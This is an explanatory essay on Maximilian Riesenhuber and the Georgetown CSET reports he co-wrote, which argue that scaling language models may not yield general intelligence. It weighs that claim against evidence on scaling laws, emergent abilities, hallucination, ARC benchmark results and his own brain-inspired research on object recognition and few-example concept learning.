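# Maximilian Riesenhuber on brain-inspired AI as a path to general intelligence

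## Who Riesenhuber is and what he has said

Maximilian Riesenhuber is a computational neuroscientist at Georgetown University who studies how the brain recognises objects and learns to sort them into categories. He has also written with colleagues at a Georgetown policy institute about Chinese research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In their latest joint report, from January 2025, they argue that making language models bigger may not lead to AGI, and that the United States should also support other approaches, including methods drawn from the brain.

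Riesenhuber trained as a physicist. According to his page at Georgetown's Center for Neuroengineering, he received a master's degree in Frankfurt in 1995 and a doctorate in computational neuroscience at MIT in 2000, working with Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision in brains and machines. He is now a professor of neuroscience at Georgetown University Medical Center and co-directs the Center for Neuroengineering. His laboratory combines computer models with behavioural tests, brain scans and EEG (recordings of electrical activity at the scalp). His Georgetown department profile, *Maximilian Riesenhuber, PhD*, describes object recognition as "a gateway to understanding the neural bases of intelligent behavior".

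Riesenhuber's funders include the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and its research agency DARPA, and industry. Laboratories like his would stand to gain if the government followed the advice to fund alternatives to language models. That is not a reason to reject the advice, but *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, makes the same kind of point about the other side when it criticizes companies with a financial interest in their own models for drowning out the public debate.

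The policy institute is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service set up in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security. William Hannas, its lead analyst, was formerly the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China. Huey-Meei Chang is its senior specialist on Chinese science and technology, and Daniel Chou is a data scientist there. Riesenhuber is the only neuroscientist of the four.

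### What the terms mean

A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network made of simple computing units. Developers train it first to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further after that. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, and LLMs typically have billions to trillions of these adjustable values, or parameters. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power. Hannas and colleagues confine their 2025 analysis to text models but extend its conclusions to models that also handle images, video and sound, arguing that a new kind of input or output does not make a model fundamentally more intelligent. That extension is contestable and widens their claim a good deal.

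They also write "general artificial intelligence" where most people would write AGI. They explain in an endnote that the usual term has historical associations with emotion, social intelligence and consciousness, which a general AI may or may not need. Their definition is otherwise fairly ordinary. An AI counts as general if it can do most of what the human mind can do, at least as well as people and on many different kinds of task. Their examples are image and video understanding, continual learning, planning, reasoning, skill transfer and creativity. Continual learning (taking in new things without losing old ones) and skill transfer are close to what Riesenhuber's laboratory studies. Including them in the definition counts against a system that stops learning when its training ends, but such a system could still qualify by doing very well on the rest, because the definition requires only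 most of what the mind can do.

"Brain-inspired AI" causes more trouble. A serviceable definition is AI whose design or learning rules draw on findings about how brains work. But Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *China AI-Brain Research*, distinguish three levels at which the phrase can apply:

- On the most basic level all AI is brain-inspired, because intelligence as we know it comes from brains and engineers took ideas such as neural networks and connection weights from biology.
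- On the second level, which they call "weak", researchers try to reproduce a mental skill such as causal reasoning or telling an object from its background. Whether the algorithm has anything in common with the brain's own does not matter, and the inspiration is a metaphor.
- On the third level, which they call "strong", researchers write accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes and run them on a computer to reproduce the behaviour.

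An LLM is brain-inspired in the basic sense and arguably in the weak one, so the claim that AGI needs brain-inspired AI is nearly trivial on one reading. On the strong reading, it is a bold bet that engineers will have to copy biological mechanisms in some detail. The CSET authors have used the term in more than one sense. In 2020 they were mainly concerned with the strong sense. In 2025 their chief example of a past success was deep reinforcement learning, the combination of layered networks and learning from reward behind the Go program AlphaGo. That method takes ideas from neuroscience but is far from an accurate description of brain processes.

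In the first endnote of *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which CSET published in July 2023, Riesenhuber and his co-authors distinguish brain-inspired AI from cognitive AI. Brain-inspired AI, as they define it there, aims to improve AI systems with insights from neuroscience. Cognitive AI aims directly for AGI by emulating human cognition, and neuroscience can help with this but does not constrain it. Their example of cognitive AI is the LLM, but they do not use the term consistently. Near the end of the report, they describe a debate between advocates of LLMs and "proponents of cognitive or neuroscience-based approaches", as if LLMs were not cognitive AI.

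### What he has said himself

Riesenhuber does not appear to have published anything on AGI as sole author. The statements he has made on his own are narrower, and most concern learning.

Riesenhuber writes on his laboratory page that he wants to turn insights about the brain into "neuromorphic AI" and "augmented cognition". The latter means supporting or extending human abilities, for instance through hybrid brain-machine systems. He adds that engineered pattern recognition, such as machine vision or speech recognition, "still" lags far behind people in robustness, flexibility and the ability to learn from few examples. The department's profile page has nearly the same sentence. Neither page is dated, so the comparison may not hold for the systems of 2026.

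An undated announcement by Georgetown's Center for Neuroengineering, *CNE Affiliates awarded Department of Defense funds*, describes his project for the US Army Research Office. In it he calls the brain "still unparalleled in its ability to build on prior learning" and says computers struggle with this. The grant pays for brain-imaging experiments with Peter Bandettini of the National Institute of Mental Health. They will test what Riesenhuber calls a "neuromorphic, that is brain-like, learning algorithm", which predicts what information different brain areas exchange while a person learns something new. He applies "neuromorphic" to a learning rule, whereas his CSET colleagues used "neuromorphic computing" in 2020 for hardware that imitates biological circuits. The project puts his own research near the strong end of brain-inspired AI, since the algorithm has to match what happens inside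 real brains as well as produce the right behaviour. The military hopes in the announcement come from Chou Hung, a programme manager at the Army Research Laboratory, who expects the work to yield principles that strengthen AI "for the future Army".

Riesenhuber's most recent remarks appear in a June 2026 Georgetown University news release, *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking*. He was senior author of the study it describes, in which people practised sorting pictures of cars until the task moved out of the prefrontal cortex, a region the brain uses for deliberate thought. He suggests that this shift could free the prefrontal cortex and let the brain use the old skill as a building block for a new one. The release paraphrases him as saying that current AI models lack this capability. He is discussing continual learning, and does not mention AGI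 or language models, or claim that an AI without this ability could never become general.

In May 2023 Riesenhuber was due to speak at Stanford University on whether AI will make us obsolete. The notice from Georgetown's Center for Neuroengineering, *CNE Co-Director Max Riesenhuber to discuss “Will AI make us obsolete?”* (2023), gives the talk's title and venue but not what he planned to say. No recording or transcript seems to be public, and the title alone doesn't show how he would answer the question.

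Speaking only for himself, Riesenhuber says that brains build on earlier learning in a way machines cannot yet, and that studying how brains do this should lead to better learning algorithms. Many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI could agree with both claims. He goes from these claims to doubts about LLMs as a path to AGI only in texts he signed with others.

### The reports with and without his name

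He co-wrote three CSET reports. In the 2023 report, the four authors looked for evidence in scientific papers that China was really working towards AGI. The second, from March 2024, surveys Chinese research on non-therapeutic brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. It is the least relevant here because, as the authors noted when they announced it in a 2023 endnote, only a few of the 4,078 Chinese-authored BCI papers they had found had a specific AGI focus. Only the 2025 report takes on LLMs directly.

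Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 report identifies who wrote which passages. Both mention an unnamed "subject matter expert" who judged the technical content of the Chinese papers. Riesenhuber's background makes him the most likely candidate, but that is a guess. It is safest to assume only that he was willing to put his name to each report as a whole, and not to attribute any single sentence to him.

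Much of the 2025 report also consists of other people's opinions. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, gives its flattest rejection of scaling, saying that adding parameters to existing large models cannot achieve AGI. Hannas and colleagues plainly sympathise. They call the concerns of scientists like Zhu "well-founded" and write that leading Chinese scientists and officials "realize" that LLMs have fundamental limitations, which implies that the limitations are real. But they do not themselves say that scaling cannot achieve AGI, so it would be a mistake to quote Zhu's claim as Riesenhuber's view.

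Riesenhuber is not an author of two earlier CSET reports that often come up alongside these. The 2020 report covers brain-inspired AI, BCIs and connectomics, the mapping of the connections between neurons in a brain. At the time, scientists had complete maps for a roundworm with 302 neurons and for a fly brain with some 25,000. A human brain has about 86 billion, and Hannas and colleagues expected no full human map soon. They also wrote that a brain's wiring limits what it can compute but does not by itself determine it. Some of the Chinese scientists in their study thought AGI might one day come out of this research, but Hannas and colleagues saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough.

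The other report, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China’s Advanced AI Research*, sets out five ways in which someone might in theory build a general AI:

1. Take cues from human behaviour and write machine algorithms that emulate it. This is the majority approach, and the one the authors associate with mainstream machine learning.
2. Reverse-engineer a human brain, on the assumption that intelligence will emerge from the copy.
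3. Run algorithms fast enough to recreate the optimising work that natural selection did over evolutionary history.
4. Widen the definition of intelligence, so that any newly designed system able to achieve a wide range of goals counts, however unlike a person it is.
5. Join people and machines through BCIs.

LLMs belong to the first category. Riesenhuber's laboratory work fits none of the categories neatly, because he looks for learning principles in the brain that an engineer could reuse, without trying to rebuild the brain. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the categories merge in practice and that "no one knows for certain how advanced AI will be realized". Riesenhuber did not make that acknowledgment himself, but he later signed a report that relies on this earlier CSET work.

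### How far the claim goes

The joint position became firmer between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 study assumed that the path to AGI runs through modelling human cognition, but warned that this "may not even be the quickest or most likely approach". It made little case against LLMs, describing them as "demonstrably successful" and the argument between the two camps as "far from resolved".

By January 2025 the four take a quite different tone. They write that a general AI must be able to reason and to separate facts from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true), and that LLMs have no explicit mechanism for either. They see "no theoretical basis" for the hope that reasoning will emerge as models get better at predicting the next word. They consider what LLMs can do "a far cry" from general AI.

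Some of the difference may come from the questions they asked. In 2023 they wanted to know whether China's interest in AGI was genuine, which didn't require them to pick a method. Two years later they set out to collect criticisms of LLMs, so that report would tend to sound critical. There is no sign of whether Riesenhuber himself changed his mind in between.

The 2025 report asks whether LLMs are a path to AGI or a dead end but never fully answers. It leaves room for hybrids in which brain-like algorithms supplement an LLM, and it says only that China's wider spread of research "may" give it an advantage. It recommends government and institutional support for a "multifaceted approach to general AI". The argument for funding several approaches needs a reasonable chance that LLMs will stall and some chance that another method would then do better, but it does not need brain-inspired AI to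 be the method that works. The report's diagnosis of what LLMs lack is a much stronger claim and much easier to test. If LLMs turn out to reason well without the explicit mechanism the report says they lack, the diagnosis is wrong, and the argument for funding several approaches loses most of its urgency, though it may still have some merit.

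## Why scaling language models may not be enough

In the 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues argue that LLMs have no explicit mechanism for reasoning or for telling fact from invention, and that making the models bigger will not supply one. Fixes such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, improve the results, but they think the model still lacks a "reasoning engine". They therefore advise supporting other approaches.

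Few people would dispute that an AGI has to reason. Developers do not build a separate reasoning component or fact store into an LLM. Hannas and colleagues contrast this with the brain, which has dedicated modules for episodic memory, mathematics and reasoning. The weak point in the argument is the inference that LLMs have no real ability to reason because they have no explicit mechanism for it.

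Arithmetic shows why that step is risky. LLMs have no built-in mechanism for addition, and early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues point out in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) that models a few generations later could add numbers with 50 or more digits. But such a model might still get 3913 + 92 wrong if the user phrased the question slightly differently. So models learned to add without a built-in mechanism, though the lack of one may be why they did it unreliably.

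Hannas and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tang Xiaojuan, Zhu Songchun and others as evidence that LLMs reason badly. Tang's team replaced the meaningful words in reasoning problems with arbitrary symbols, and the models of the time did noticeably worse. Hannas and colleagues conclude that the models' vast memory for text had hidden their weak reasoning. That is a fair reading of the 2023 models, but people also reason better about familiar situations than about bare symbols, so the result doesn't show that this kind of system cannot reason.

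### What scaling promises

A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's size, data or computing power to its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For computing power *C*, the law has this form:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss and *C*₀ is a constant. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the exponent at about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

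An endnote in the 2025 report describes the scaling law as a rule that a network's power grows "in proportion" to its size, data and computing resources. This is wrong. The returns diminish steeply, which would have helped the report's case. People who favour scaling know this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. They favour scaling because the gains are predictable, and because a small fall in loss can go with a large improvement in what a model can do. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that in October 2026 Google DeepMind still credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute, along with organisational investment.

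There is also an argument that better prediction should produce reasoning. Hannas and colleagues attribute it to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who credits the intuition to his former student Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist. On this view, LLMs already reason, because they can predict the next symbol, and prediction is a plausible theory of how the brain learns. Sutskever's favourite example is a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page, where a reader must have followed the clues to predict the name. Hannas and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say there is no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to come out of prediction. The argument leaves open whether training on a realistic amount of text would teach a model to reason, or whether the model would find simpler shortcuts that predict almost as well.

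Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten programs built on human knowledge of chess, Go, speech and vision. Judging by that record, copying the brain's particular solutions seems unlikely to succeed. But the general methods Sutton recommends are search and learning, not language models specifically. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs are not a path to AGI because they do not learn from their own experience.

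### Whether new abilities appear with scale

Some researchers hoped that scaling would produce reasoning suddenly, once models passed a certain size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Hannas and colleagues reject this hope, relying on Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

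Schaeffer and colleagues trace most of the jumps to the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and counts only if every token is right. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the tokens are independent. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from about 0.1% to 11% to 60%. On a graph, the model's gradual improvement looks like a sudden new ability.

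"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It compares four GPT-3 models, the largest 500 times the size of the smallest, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted as correct, performance seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

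Other researchers dispute how far this goes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams still had a tipping point when training loss fell below a certain level, even with graded scores such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists tasks where jumps persist, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation.

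Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right, their result does little to weaken the case for scaling. They found that ability rises smoothly and predictably with model size, which would encourage anyone planning to invest in more computing power. They also say explicitly that LLMs may have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages, a qualification that Hannas and colleagues leave out.

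### Bigger models and wrong answers

The report's claim about hallucination is better supported. Hannas and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues to argue that wrong answers become more likely as models grow. Zhou's team gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which meant the model declined or gave a response that wasn't an answer. Larger models, and those with extra training to follow instructions, got more questions right, but they also avoided fewer and gave plausible wrong answers instead. The team found no difficulty level, however low, at which users could rely on the models, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

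The models failed less often, but a larger share of their failures were confident errors. The study covers models only up to GPT-4 and leaves out those that use tools or reason at length, though Zhou and colleagues also collected examples of the same faults in OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hannas and colleagues consider the problem inherent in neural networks, which fill gaps between the examples they have seen and do not store facts separately from what they fill in. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of it to developers' goals, since training usually penalised answers that hedged. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, similarly concludes that models learn to guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". In OpenAI's example, a test of obscure facts, o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while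 GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, with almost as many correct answers as o4-mini. Better incentives thus removed about two thirds of the errors. Getting a quarter of the questions wrong is still bad, so the objection still applies here, though less strongly.

### The ARC puzzles

The report's most concrete evidence on reasoning is in an endnote about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. A solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. Hannas and colleagues wrote that people solve about 80% of the puzzles on average, while the best AI systems solve around 30%.

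That comparison was out of date before they published it. Only weeks earlier, in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a new OpenAI model, o3, had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and each test puzzle cost about $26 even in the cheaper setting, against about $5 for a person. Still, o3's score was a very large jump from the 5% GPT-4o had scored that year.

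Both sides can use ARC Prize's explanation. Chollet co-founded the organisation, and Hannas and colleagues quote him complaining that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". ARC Prize wrote that no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4, and that scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 was not enough. But it also said o3 fixed the basic limitation of LLMs, their inability to recombine what they know when they meet something new. It guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning before answering.

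ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the old format, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC-AGI-2 figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

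| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best verified frontier model | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning preserved | 99.9% |

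ARC Prize does not treat a high score as proof of AGI, and said so about o3. But these puzzles are no longer an example of something that people do well and AI does badly.

### Reasoning in 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of reasoning than exams, because a model cannot have memorised the answer. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

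In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues gave cover letters, travel itineraries and school essays as examples of what LLMs might be good enough for. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49. Graders first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

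It is hard to say what "reasoning engine" means in the claim that these systems lack one. If it means whatever lets a system solve hard problems it has not seen before, they have one, at least in mathematics and parts of physics. They may well lack a separate component that engineers designed for reasoning, but they evidently do not need one. Mathematics is a favourable case, though. Lean rejects false steps, so developers can use it as an external filter for a model's fabrications, and few other subjects have anything like it.

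The evidence on physical action is more mixed. Hannas and colleagues object that LLMs get their knowledge from text and not from dealing with the world. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, which is remarkable for a language model but far from reliable, even in simulation.

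### Memory and appetite for data

The report's objection holds up better on continual learning. Hannas and colleagues argue that LLMs cannot easily take in knowledge beyond their context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, without retraining. Developers now mostly work around this by having the model keep notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games.

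How well such a memory works depends heavily on the set-up. At the same reasoning setting, ARC Prize measured 54.8% for GPT-6 Astra when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI had described the same effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 run lasted nine hours, whereas a person in a job keeps learning for years. It is unclear whether files and summaries will work over that length of time. This weakness is also the closest to the one Riesenhuber himself has pointed out, that machines do not build on earlier learning as brains do.

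LLMs also need far more data than people. They train on trillions of tokens, while the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training models on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The gap is at least ten-thousandfold. Yet once trained, GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game quickly. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels in games it had never seen. Because the report defines AGI by what a system can do, wasteful training matters mainly for its expense, except in fields where little data exists.

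### What deserves the credit

Much of the progress since 2024 came from methods other than bigger models and more text. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers also added search over many candidate answers and a "harness", the software around a model that runs code and stores results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, argues in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* that the harness is symbolic AI, an older approach that uses explicit rules. He thinks the field is already moving away from scaling without admitting it.

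Marcus is right that symbols help. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13% to 95% without changing its weights. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and plan with it. It also allows a second try at games that went badly. Better models also helped. In ARC Prize's tests without the extra memory settings, the top score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September 2026. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the games' rules in its own symbolic shorthand, so a large enough network can apparently learn to devise symbols itself.

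Much of this progress counts as brain-inspired by the report's own standards. Hannas and colleagues put deep reinforcement learning under that heading because layered networks resemble the brain's sensory hierarchy, and learning from rewards resembles how brains learn strategies. They also write that linking an LLM to specialised outside programs, such as one for mathematics, would make the whole system more like a brain. An LLM with tools and reinforcement learning fits both descriptions. By this standard brain-inspired AI has done very well, but the firms behind it include the ones Hannas and colleagues accuse of an LLM monoculture, which makes their complaint much weaker.

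One could instead say that reinforcement learning in LLMs does not count as brain-inspired, because it copies nothing specific from the brain. But then it is hard to see why AlphaGo should count, and the report would lose its main example of a brain-inspired AI achievement. These results support Sutton's view at least as well, since he recommended search and learning.

The history does support a more modest version of the report's advice. Researchers spent decades developing reinforcement learning, mostly outside language modelling, and it was ready when LLM developers needed it. A government that wants another such method to be developed has a reason to fund research on things other than LLMs, including the brain.

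## What the brain might contribute

If LLMs stall before reaching AGI, brain-inspired systems could fail too, or engineers could succeed with a method that draws little on either. The case for brain-inspired AI therefore needs its own evidence. Its advocates mostly point out that the brain is the only general intelligence we know of, and that neuroscience has helped AI before.

### The brain as existing proof

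Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuroAI and Beyond* on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They advocate "NeuroAI", meaning AI informed by neuroscience. They call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that a body may be crucial to general intelligence, since every agent that people agree is intelligent has one. They hypothesise that AGI will need a body too, though a body alone may not be enough.

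Brains prove that a physical system can be generally intelligent and run on about 20 watts. But they don't prove that other designs can't work, or that copying the brain is the quickest way to build another intelligent system. Every agreed example of intelligence also digests food, which hardly anyone thinks AGI will have to do. To show that a feature of the brain is necessary, one would have to explain what it does and why nothing else could do the same job.

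Sceptics often compare AI with flight, where engineers succeeded without flapping wings. Zador, Richards and colleagues, who call for investment in NeuroAI in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reply that aircraft designers do not aim for "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI developers aim for human-level intelligence (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*). This is a fair point about goals, but the 2025 CSET report defines AGI by what a system can do. An aircraft that could do everything birds do as well as they do would meet that kind of standard, regardless of how it flew.

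The comparison with birds is more useful for finding gaps in what machines can do. In *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) notes that no aircraft could replace a carrier pigeon for delivering one small parcel until drones arrived. On that view, biology is worth studying mainly where AI still does badly.

The historical argument is sound but relies on old examples. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts laid the foundation for artificial neural networks in 1943, when they described neurons as simple on-off logic devices while trying to explain the nervous system. Studies of the visual cortex later inspired convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns throughout an image.

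AlphaGo, the 2025 report's main example, drew partly on that work because it used convolutional networks. Neuroscience's contribution to its reinforcement learning is less clear. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out how a program could learn from errors in its predictions of reward before neuroscientists discovered that dopamine neurons signal such errors.

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations between neuroscience and AI for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). The connection is growing, but much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. Duarte writes that the mechanisms behind recent achievements in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little".

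### Recognising an object wherever it appears

Riesenhuber's best-known model, later called HMAX, belongs to this older tradition. He and Poggio published it in 1999 to explain how the visual cortex recognises an object despite changes in its position and size. The model alternates two kinds of layer. In a matching layer, each unit responds strongly when its patch of the image resembles a particular pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. In a pooling layer, each unit takes input from several matching units that respond to the same pattern at neighbouring positions or sizes, and passes on only the largest response. The next matching layer combines these outputs into more complex patterns, and eventually units respond to whole objects.

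A small example shows why the model takes the largest response instead of the sum. Suppose three detectors respond to the same edge at neighbouring positions. Each gives 1.0 if the edge is at its own position, 0.5 if it is one step away and 0 if it is further off.

| Image | Left, middle and right detectors | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge in the middle | 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Same edge, one step to the right | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
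| No proper edge, three poor matches | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When the edge moves, the sum falls by a quarter and the maximum stays the same. The sum also does not distinguish the shifted edge from three poor matches, while the maximum separates them easily. The drawback is that the pooling unit no longer registers which of the three positions the edge was in.

A system that already ignores small shifts can learn a new object from fewer examples, because it does not need to see the object in every position. But the model was mainly a contribution to neuroscience. Kunihiko Fukushima had already built a network with alternating layers of this kind around 1980. Taking the maximum, or "max pooling", became a common step in image-recognition networks, though it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the 1999 paper.

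### Learning a concept from two examples

Riesenhuber's most direct contribution to the AI question is a later paper, *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* (Rule and Riesenhuber, 2021), which tested whether a network learns a new visual concept faster by comparing it with concepts it already has. For example, a car wheel looks somewhat like a bicycle wheel or a wheelchair, but not much like a fence or a bugle. Those similarities and differences might be enough for a network to identify car wheels without learning their shape from scratch.

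They used GoogLeNet, a standard deep network for recognising images, and enlarged its output layer from 1,000 to 2,000 categories. They trained it on about 2.4 million photographs, about 1,200 per category. The trained network ranked the correct label first 44.9% of the time and in its top five 73.0% of the time.

Rule and Riesenhuber next chose 100 categories that were not among the 2,000 and trained simple yes-or-no classifiers to recognise each one. Some classifiers received "conceptual" features, the 2,000 category scores that the network computes just before its final decision. Others received "generic" features from one of three earlier layers, which describe what is in the image without sorting it into categories. Training sets ranged from 2 to 128 images, half of them showing the target category. They repeated each test with 20 random selections of images, training 14,000 classifiers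 for each set of features.

They measured performance by d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a classifier separates members of a category from everything else, with zero meaning chance. Conceptual features did better than the best generic ones when the classifier had between 2 and 32 positive examples, and the advantage was largest with the fewest examples. At 64 examples the advantage was only 0.041, which was not statistically significant. With one positive and one negative example, performance was generally poor. Rule and Riesenhuber had picked the negative examples at random, and they suggest that a closely related one would help, as it does in experiments with people.

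This is good evidence that a network can use old concepts to learn new ones, but much weaker evidence for a new kind of AI. The gain came in an ordinary deep network with ordinary training, and the idea from neuroscience was about which layer to use. Rule and Riesenhuber also tried HMAX, which is closer to Riesenhuber's theory of the brain, and found a similar pattern but lower performance overall. The "two examples" also don't include the 2.4 million images used earlier in training. Similarly, an LLM can pick up a new task from a short prompt after training on trillions of tokens.

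The experiment also did little to test continual learning. The classifiers were outside GoogLeNet, which did not change while they learned, so it could not forget anything. A person who learns what a platypus is can then use that concept to learn about something else. To do the same, a machine has to add the new concept without damaging the ones it already has. The experiment's concepts were also purely visual, and Rule and Riesenhuber acknowledge that everyday concepts are much richer.

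### Testing the idea in people

The Army-funded project addresses both gaps. Georgetown's Center for Neuroengineering illustrates the theory with the platypus, which one could describe by listing its fur, bill, webbed feet and tail, or just by saying that it looks like a cross between a duck, a sea otter and a beaver. Riesenhuber wants to know how the brain uses earlier learning in this way "without interfering with it". Artificial neural networks are prone to such interference because training on a new task changes connection strengths that older tasks rely on. Performance on the older tasks can then collapse, a problem known as catastrophic interference.

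Bandettini's laboratory can measure activity in separate layers of the cortex, which should help the team work out what information enters a brain area, what happens to it there and what leaves. The team uses objects that people know through several senses, as they know dogs by their fur, bark and smell. The 2021 paper suggested another test, which is whether brain signals for recently learned concepts arrive later than signals for concepts learned earlier, as they should if new concepts depend on old ones.

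The car-sorting study that Riesenhuber's group released in June 2026 is consistent with the idea that the brain reuses old skills, but he offered that idea only as a suggestion. Even if a study in people clearly supported it, someone would still have to turn it into an algorithm and show that it works better than the notes, files and retraining that LLM developers already use.

### Copying the wiring

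Connectomics uses the brain more literally. Once researchers have a wiring diagram, they can give each simulated neuron simple rules of activity and run the network to see what it does. Bing Brunton of the University of Washington describes an example in the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues. In 2025 her group and its collaborators simulated circuits from a fruit fly's wiring diagram, and the simulation produced rhythms suitable for moving the legs. They plan to connect such models to a simulated fly body.

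Getting a walking rhythm from a wiring diagram is impressive but a long way from an AI that learns or reasons. The workshop's engineers hope for an electronic "twin" of a fully mapped mouse brain within five years, a monkey brain within ten and a human brain in twenty or more. They warn that their five-year goals may be too optimistic.

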